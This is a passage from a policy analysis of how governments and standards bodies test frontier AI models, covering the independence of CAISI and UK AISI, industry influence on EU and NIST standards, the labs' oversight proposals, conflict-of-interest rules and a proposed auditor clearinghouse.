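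Others argue that a closer relationship could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the government has left it out of important work. In June a White House national-security memo mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI. A CAISI official who works near Kratsios could at least warn him when a test score is unreliable, before he acts on it.

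But influence that depends on particular officials can disappear when they leave. On 19 November the administration announced that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross had reportedly ordered the publication halt and was one of the two people due to oversee the CAISSI officials. His departure doesn't in itself restart publication.

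More changes may follow from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in early October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

Independence also helps in standards work. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for test bodies, requires them to be impartial and to watch for pressure from people who control them. A foreign test body will trust an American result more readily if it believes the American testers could have published an unwelcome one. Members of SC 42 already have reason to be wary of CAISI, because part of its job is to secure American dominance of international standards. If CAISI's staff report to the president's office, they may find it harder to persuade those members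 that a proposed scoring rule is purely technical.

### Did the tests influence the restrictions on Anthropic?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, saying the company had addressed the government's safety concerns.

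Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It attributed the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including the investor David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

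Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) similarly reports that Wiles didn't usually deal with day-to-day AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. She helped the administration start talking to Anthropic again.

Journalists got much of this from people with a stake in the dispute, who may have exaggerated their own part. The tests may also have mattered in less visible ways, since Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and someone had to judge whether the company had fixed the problem. But Transformer also found that the centre had only a peripheral role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the Anthropic case doesn't look like an exception.

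One way to tell whether a test influenced a decision is to ask whether a different score would have changed it. If Commerce had announced beforehand that it would restrict any model that completed a simulated attack in more than half of its attempts, outsiders could compare the score with the decision. In June, neither such a rule nor the centre's report was public.

The executive order may lead to something similar, since it directs agencies to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". But the agencies will measure cyber capability with the classified process, so the public may learn that a model crossed the threshold without learning how the government determined this.

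Using a method in a real decision would also help improve it. A company facing a ban has a strong reason to look for flaws in the harness, the scoring rule and the number of attempts, and a standards committee could learn from its complaints where the procedure needs tightening. If officials decide without the test, the method doesn't get this scrutiny.

### Why UK AISI's work is easier to see

UK AISI can't block a model either, but it has given developers information they wanted. Some OpenAI and Anthropic system cards credit it, and not CAISI, with finding vulnerabilities, which developers can then try to fix before release. According to Transformer, the institute also contributes to British regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

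These credits reflect visibility as well as skill. UK AISI's larger budget and staff would explain part of any real difference. UK AISI has had an interim director since September 2025, so having a permanent director would not explain it.

Permission to publish probably matters more. The International Network could build its guide on UK AISI's elicitation protocol and NIST AI 800-2 because both were public. American methods can therefore spread as well as British ones when the US government releases them.

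### Access that companies can refuse

The June executive order keeps testing in the United States voluntary. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Thirty days may be enough for a small team to run tests it has already prepared. Validating a new method takes longer, especially if several test bodies have to run it on the same version of a model and compare results. An agreement between one company and one government centre doesn't give the other bodies access. A company could also end its cooperation after an embarrassing report, which gives officials a reason to be cautious about what they publish. Independent testing firms have the same reason for caution, because the labs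 can limit their access or stop using them.

New York's new state programme shows how much this access matters. Governor Kathy Hochul launched it in November at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. But its researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out. The RAISE Act will require companies to disclose more about their safety work from January 2027, though it won't let the state test unreleased models. The programme therefore can't do the pre-release work that CAISSI does with far less money.

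A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to examine each model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

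The bill would solve the access problem by giving the models to the NSA, an intelligence agency that is much less likely than NIST to explain its methods to an international committee. Congress could reduce this secrecy by requiring the NSA to share its methods with CAISSI, and by giving CAISSI the staff and authority to publish unclassified versions.

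## Do AI labs shape the standards in their own favour?

AI labs have a motive to influence how governments test their models, and several ways to do it. Companies and consultancies hold many of the seats on the European AI committee, and campaigners complain that model developers had special access to the people who wrote the EU's code of practice. It is much harder to show that a lab's influence weakened a particular test, because outsiders can rarely see what the lab asked for and what changed afterwards.

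### Why involve the labs at all?

Only the labs' own staff have worked with the strongest models throughout their development, with access to the training data. They also know which tests failed. Without that experience, a committee can choose a test that gives consistent results but measures the wrong thing. A committee looking for a coding test in 2025, for example, might well have written SWE-bench Verified into a standard, since the labs were regularly citing it. OpenAI later exposed the benchmark's faults.

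There is also a practical argument for involving industry. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that private companies are the main users of harmonised standards. It said that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise. A committee without industry members might demand something that no developer could do.

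The objection is that a company shouldn't help set the standards for testing its own models. The company can benefit even if everyone acts honestly, because reasonable people disagree about some of the choices testers have to make, such as how to count attempts in which a model cheated. A lab scientist can sincerely prefer a rule that happens to make the model look less dangerous, and scientists from other labs may well agree.

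Labs can also influence which risks get tested. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that policy on outside evaluation has adopted the developers' focus on catastrophes and neglects more common harms. It cites a draft bill from Anthropic that would have the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

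Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations concerned with AI evaluation, so they have their own interest in a wider market for it. Governments also have their own reasons to put catastrophic risks first, as the US government did when it chose chemistry for DualChem.

A large lab may even benefit from tests that are too strict. If a required test cost $5 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of its revenue on it, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. So even if labs asked for tougher rules, they may still have been acting in their own interests.

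Much of this disagreement is about whether labs can contribute expertise without gaining some control over the standards. American drug companies run their own clinical trials, and since 1992 they have paid fees that fund the government's review of the results. But the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. AI labs could similarly supply data and describe their failed tests, while other people chose the scoring rule and the pass mark. Officials would need enough skill to recognise when a lab's technical objection was really commercial, which is difficult for a centre as small as the American one.

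### Who sits on the European committee

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part in JTC 21 or whom others described as taking part. It added a few from other online sources, such as conference profiles, and found 143 people in all.

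| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent, so it is reasonable to suspect that some speak for large companies, though others may work for small firms or public bodies.

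In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials said that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200, the campaigners missed 57, and companies and consultancies held between 39% of the seats (if none of the missing experts worked for them) and 68% (if all of them did). So the campaigners' count alone can't establish that industry had a majority. But the Commission agreed at the time that it did, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

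A year later the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. This may differ from the campaigners' count because the membership had changed, because people from companies were less likely to answer, or because "independents" included consultants whom the campaigners counted with industry. The Commission didn't say how many experts had replied, and the results are on a platform that the public can't access.

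Neither count measures who does the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the drafts and at most five wrote them. A company with offices in several countries can join each country's national body and put the same view in each. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries defend their shared employer's comments.

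The emergency measures of October 2025 may increase this advantage. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the small groups finishing the late drafts were to consist of "already active experts". This saves time, because newcomers would need to learn the drafts and the rules, but it also favours organisations that could already afford to take part.

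These figures are much weaker evidence about frontier labs than about technology companies in general. The campaigners identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, but named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, such as the medical-equipment maker Philips, which has to follow the rules for high-risk products that JTC 21 is writing standards for. OpenAI has more at stake in tests for dangerous capabilities, which those standards don't cover.

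The distinction isn't clean, since Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Frontier labs also take part in other committees. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that the company participates in SC 42. This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check what OpenAI's experts ask for because SC 42's documents are closed.

In the campaigners' best example of companies pressing for a convenient standard, the companies lost. An expert who sits on both JTC 21 and SC 42 said that large American technology firms had pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard at SC 42 and was also editing JTC 21's project. Firms that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would have had little more to do. They could also fairly argue that one standard for every market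 is cheaper for everybody.

The Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers risks to an organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission's power to reject a standard therefore worked as a check on the companies, but the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

### Did the EU code lose its costly duties?

Two things would be good evidence of bias. The first is drafters removing an expensive requirement without a convincing technical reason after labs objected to it. The second is a standard that requires a method only the largest companies can afford, when a cheaper one would work about as well. To establish the first, a reader needs the successive drafts, the companies' comments and the drafters' reasons for each change.

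The EU code provides part of this record, because its chairs published three drafts before the final text. The first, from November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. Neither is among the four risks that the final code requires every signatory to assess. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a lab that doesn't have to test every major model for discrimination saves time and money.

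That fits the first sign of bias, but the drafters could have had a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and small, simple models can discriminate too. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems also cover discrimination in recruitment and lending.

The final text includes two other expensive duties, outside evaluation and strong elicitation. Labs that controlled the drafting would have had good reason to remove both. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the companies didn't get everything they wanted, although a company can benefit from weakening a code and still refuse to sign it.

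The code doesn't clearly show the second sign either. Outside evaluation and strong elicitation are expensive, but the chapter that requires them applies only to the most capable models, which mostly come from large developers. Nobody has shown that a cheaper method would find the same dangers.

The complaints about access are more specific. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that developers of general-purpose models had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants didn't attend. In April 2025 it followed up with *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint report with the German group LobbyControl. The two groups claimed that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their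 conclusion that the companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process".

There was a case for separate workshops, since the developers would have to follow the code and could discuss confidential practices more freely without competitors' customers or campaigners present. But a company could also tell the chairs that a test was impossible when nobody else in the room could disagree. If the AI Office had published notes of each workshop, with trade secrets removed, outside experts could have answered such claims before the next draft.

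*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Because the companies weren't the only ones applying pressure, their unequal access is easier to establish than its effect. To establish the effect, someone would still have to show that a lab asked the chairs to drop discrimination from the list, and that the chairs did so for that reason.

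### The unpublished comments on NIST AI 800-2

This test of bias doesn't work at all for NIST AI 800-2, the American guidance on benchmark evaluations. When NIST asked for comments, it said the centre "does not plan to publish this feedback", but warned that the emails might be subject to public disclosure.

Without the comments on the draft, readers can't tell from the final version how much the labs influenced it. For example, the draft advises considering the release of transcripts of what a model did. If the final version drops this advice, the labs may have objected, but so may a hospital, because transcripts can contain patients' details, or a security agency, because they can contain successful attacks. If the advice stays, the labs may have opposed it and lost, or never mentioned it.

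The public can read only the comments their writers chose to release, such as the one from Princeton researchers. This skews the public's view of the debate, because campaigners and academics usually want people to know what they asked for, while a company that wanted a requirement removed would have less reason to say so in public.

One of the released comments, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), came from 18 civil-rights and other advocacy groups outside the labs. They supported NIST's aim of making evaluations more rigorous. Their main complaint was that an evaluator could follow the draft carefully and never check whether a model discriminates.

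They asked NIST to recommend two kinds of test for models used in fields such as housing, lending and employment. A test for disparate treatment compares a model's answers to requests that are identical except for, say, the person's race. A test for disparate impact checks whether a model's decisions leave one group worse off overall, even if nobody mentions race. For example, a model that recommends homes by postcode could steer Black buyers away from certain areas without any data on their race.

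The signatories also wanted stricter standards for high-stakes uses, separate results for each protected group, and monitoring after deployment. NIST had advised evaluators to consider a model's worst behaviour, and the signatories asked it to count discriminatory answers as an example. They also wanted advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm, and public funding for benchmarks in housing, criminal justice, education and other fields where few exist.

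Some of these requests don't suit NIST AI 800-2. It is voluntary, so it can't "require" anything. It also covers only automated benchmarks, while the coalition asked for field tests and human review as well. NIST could address those in separate guidance.

But the comment draws on the National Fair Housing Alliance's experience of testing how several language models recommended homes to buyers. Its staff checked the raw data by hand and found invented details and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. They also warned that an evaluation stops working if the company providing the judge model withdraws it. Organisations other than labs also learn from tests that go wrong, and a fair-housing group is likely to know more than a lab about how discrimination in housing works.

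### What the labs propose

In 2026 the heads of several labs called for stronger oversight, so not all labs want as few rules as possible. Their proposals differ most on whether anyone should be able to stop a model's release.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) called for a stronger CAISI as the government's main institution for frontier safety. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). OpenAI also wanted the federal framework to override state laws on the same frontier risks. A single set of rules would be simpler to follow, but states could not adopt stricter tests for those risks.

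In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing standards and independent assessments, according to Internazionale's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Twelve days later it published a plan for international standards. The United States would lead the work, with CAISI, national industry bodies and the safety institutes of countries such as the UK, Japan and India. OpenAI said these international standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, 2026). Each government would decide whether to write them into law.

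The two September proposals are compatible, since a country could make an international test method compulsory at home. The plan also has some protection against favouritism, because OpenAI says the standards shouldn't favour particular companies, countries or business models.

Its choice of subjects still reflects OpenAI's priorities. The standards could cover the share of a lab's research that AI systems carry out by themselves, when people must review that work, and how to classify incidents. This information would be useful to outsiders, and only the labs have the data. But these subjects have little to do with the housing and lending tests that the civil-rights groups wanted.

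Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further in July by proposing a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that labs would fund the body and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. It is therefore better described as industry-funded than industry-led.

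Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would also set the benchmarks that define a frontier model, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt, which partly addresses the worry that large companies want to burden small ones.

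The board's independence would depend heavily on who chose the experts. Few people outside the labs and their contractors know how to test a frontier model, so a board could be formally independent while most of its members had recently worked for a lab. The new body would also lack, at first, the backing that FINRA has. Most brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, and the government's securities regulator has to approve its rules.

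| Proposal | Who would test | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI | No, it could only recommend safeguards |
| OpenAI's international standards, September 2026 | Depends on each country | Only if a government wrote this into law |
| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | A private body that labs pay for | Not at first, but later in the United States |
| Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's agency, June 2026 | A federal agency like the one for aviation | Yes |

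The arrangement the companies and the government have agreed on is weaker than most of these. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, and includes a promise of regular meetings on standards. Kalkar and colleagues regard it as an endorsement of self-regulation.

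Regular meetings could help technical staff settle differences between their tests. They could also give six companies a private route to officials that universities, smaller developers and civil-rights groups don't have. Outsiders could tell which was happening if the participants published agendas, attendance lists and any text they proposed.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

Kalkar and colleagues support barring evaluators from assessing a company if they or their immediate family own its shares. This matters more as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public, because a single test result could then change the value of shares held by an evaluator who used to work at the company.

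American officials must stay out of matters that would affect their own finances. For a year after leaving an employer, they must also normally avoid matters in which that employer is a party, unless their agency authorises them to take part. General guidance on testing usually isn't such a matter, so an official who has just left a lab and sold their shares can help write the guidance.

A longer and wider cooling-off period would reduce bias but waste knowledge that soon goes out of date. A better compromise would be to keep new recruits away from tests of their former employer's models but let them work on general methods, provided that their past jobs and shareholdings are public.

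Recusal works less well on standards committees, because their members are supposed to bring the knowledge of interested parties. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to base JTC 21's rules on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

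That is a good reason not to exclude companies, but it doesn't explain why their names should be secret. The campaigners had also asked for all experts' affiliations and consultants' clients to be made public. The European standards bodies' code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who else took part. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important questions about transparency remained open. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness, and requested a meeting before 16 June.

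### Publishing comments and paying outsiders

Publishing comments is probably the easiest remedy, because standards committees already have to answer the comments they receive on a draft and so have a record they could release. The Commission argues that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards. A table of comments and replies, without the full draft, would disclose much less. NIST could publish the comments on AI 800-2 after removing security-sensitive details, and say which major suggestions it rejected.

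Companies might respond by making their frankest objections in private. Agencies could discourage this by also keeping a public log of meetings about a draft.

Publishing comments doesn't help groups that can't afford to write them. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in standards work. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year to cover all subjects, from machinery to AI. The trade unions' share is €366,000, which might pay for a handful of staff.

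The four have no vote on JTC 21's drafts, but the money can still get them a real role. One of them, Small Business Standards, leads the working group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

For frontier testing, however, money for salaries and travel isn't enough. An independent expert who has never worked with an unreleased model can't easily contradict a lab scientist who says a procedure is impractical. Grants would be more useful if they came with access to models and the computing power to test them.

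### A clearinghouse for auditors

Labs currently choose most of their outside evaluators and often pay them, so evaluators who want more work have a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse to break this link. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job.

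Assigning auditors to companies makes it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable result. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that can try five auditors and publish the best result has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting an unsafe model passed. If the clearinghouse assigns one auditor and the company has to accept the result, the chance stays at 10%.

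The weak point is that joining would be voluntary, so a lab that expected a bad result could stay out. Kalkar and colleagues propose making payment compulsory and having a separate administrator choose and pay the evaluators. They would also bar evaluators from selling companies advice on fixing the problems they find, much as American law restricts the consulting that financial auditors can do for their clients.

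A July 2026 Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have annual audits, starting in 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of them. California's SB 813, passed in September, lets the state approve independent evaluators but doesn't require companies to use them.

Labs could still influence the testing methods themselves. The clearinghouse would need agreed procedures for accrediting auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that the few qualified evaluators overlap heavily with lab staff and their contractors. People who have worked together and read the same papers may overlook the same danger, even if none of them owns a share in a lab. Part of the compulsory fund would therefore pay for repeating evaluations, training new evaluators and developing shared methods, so that people from outside this circle could look for what the existing tests miss.
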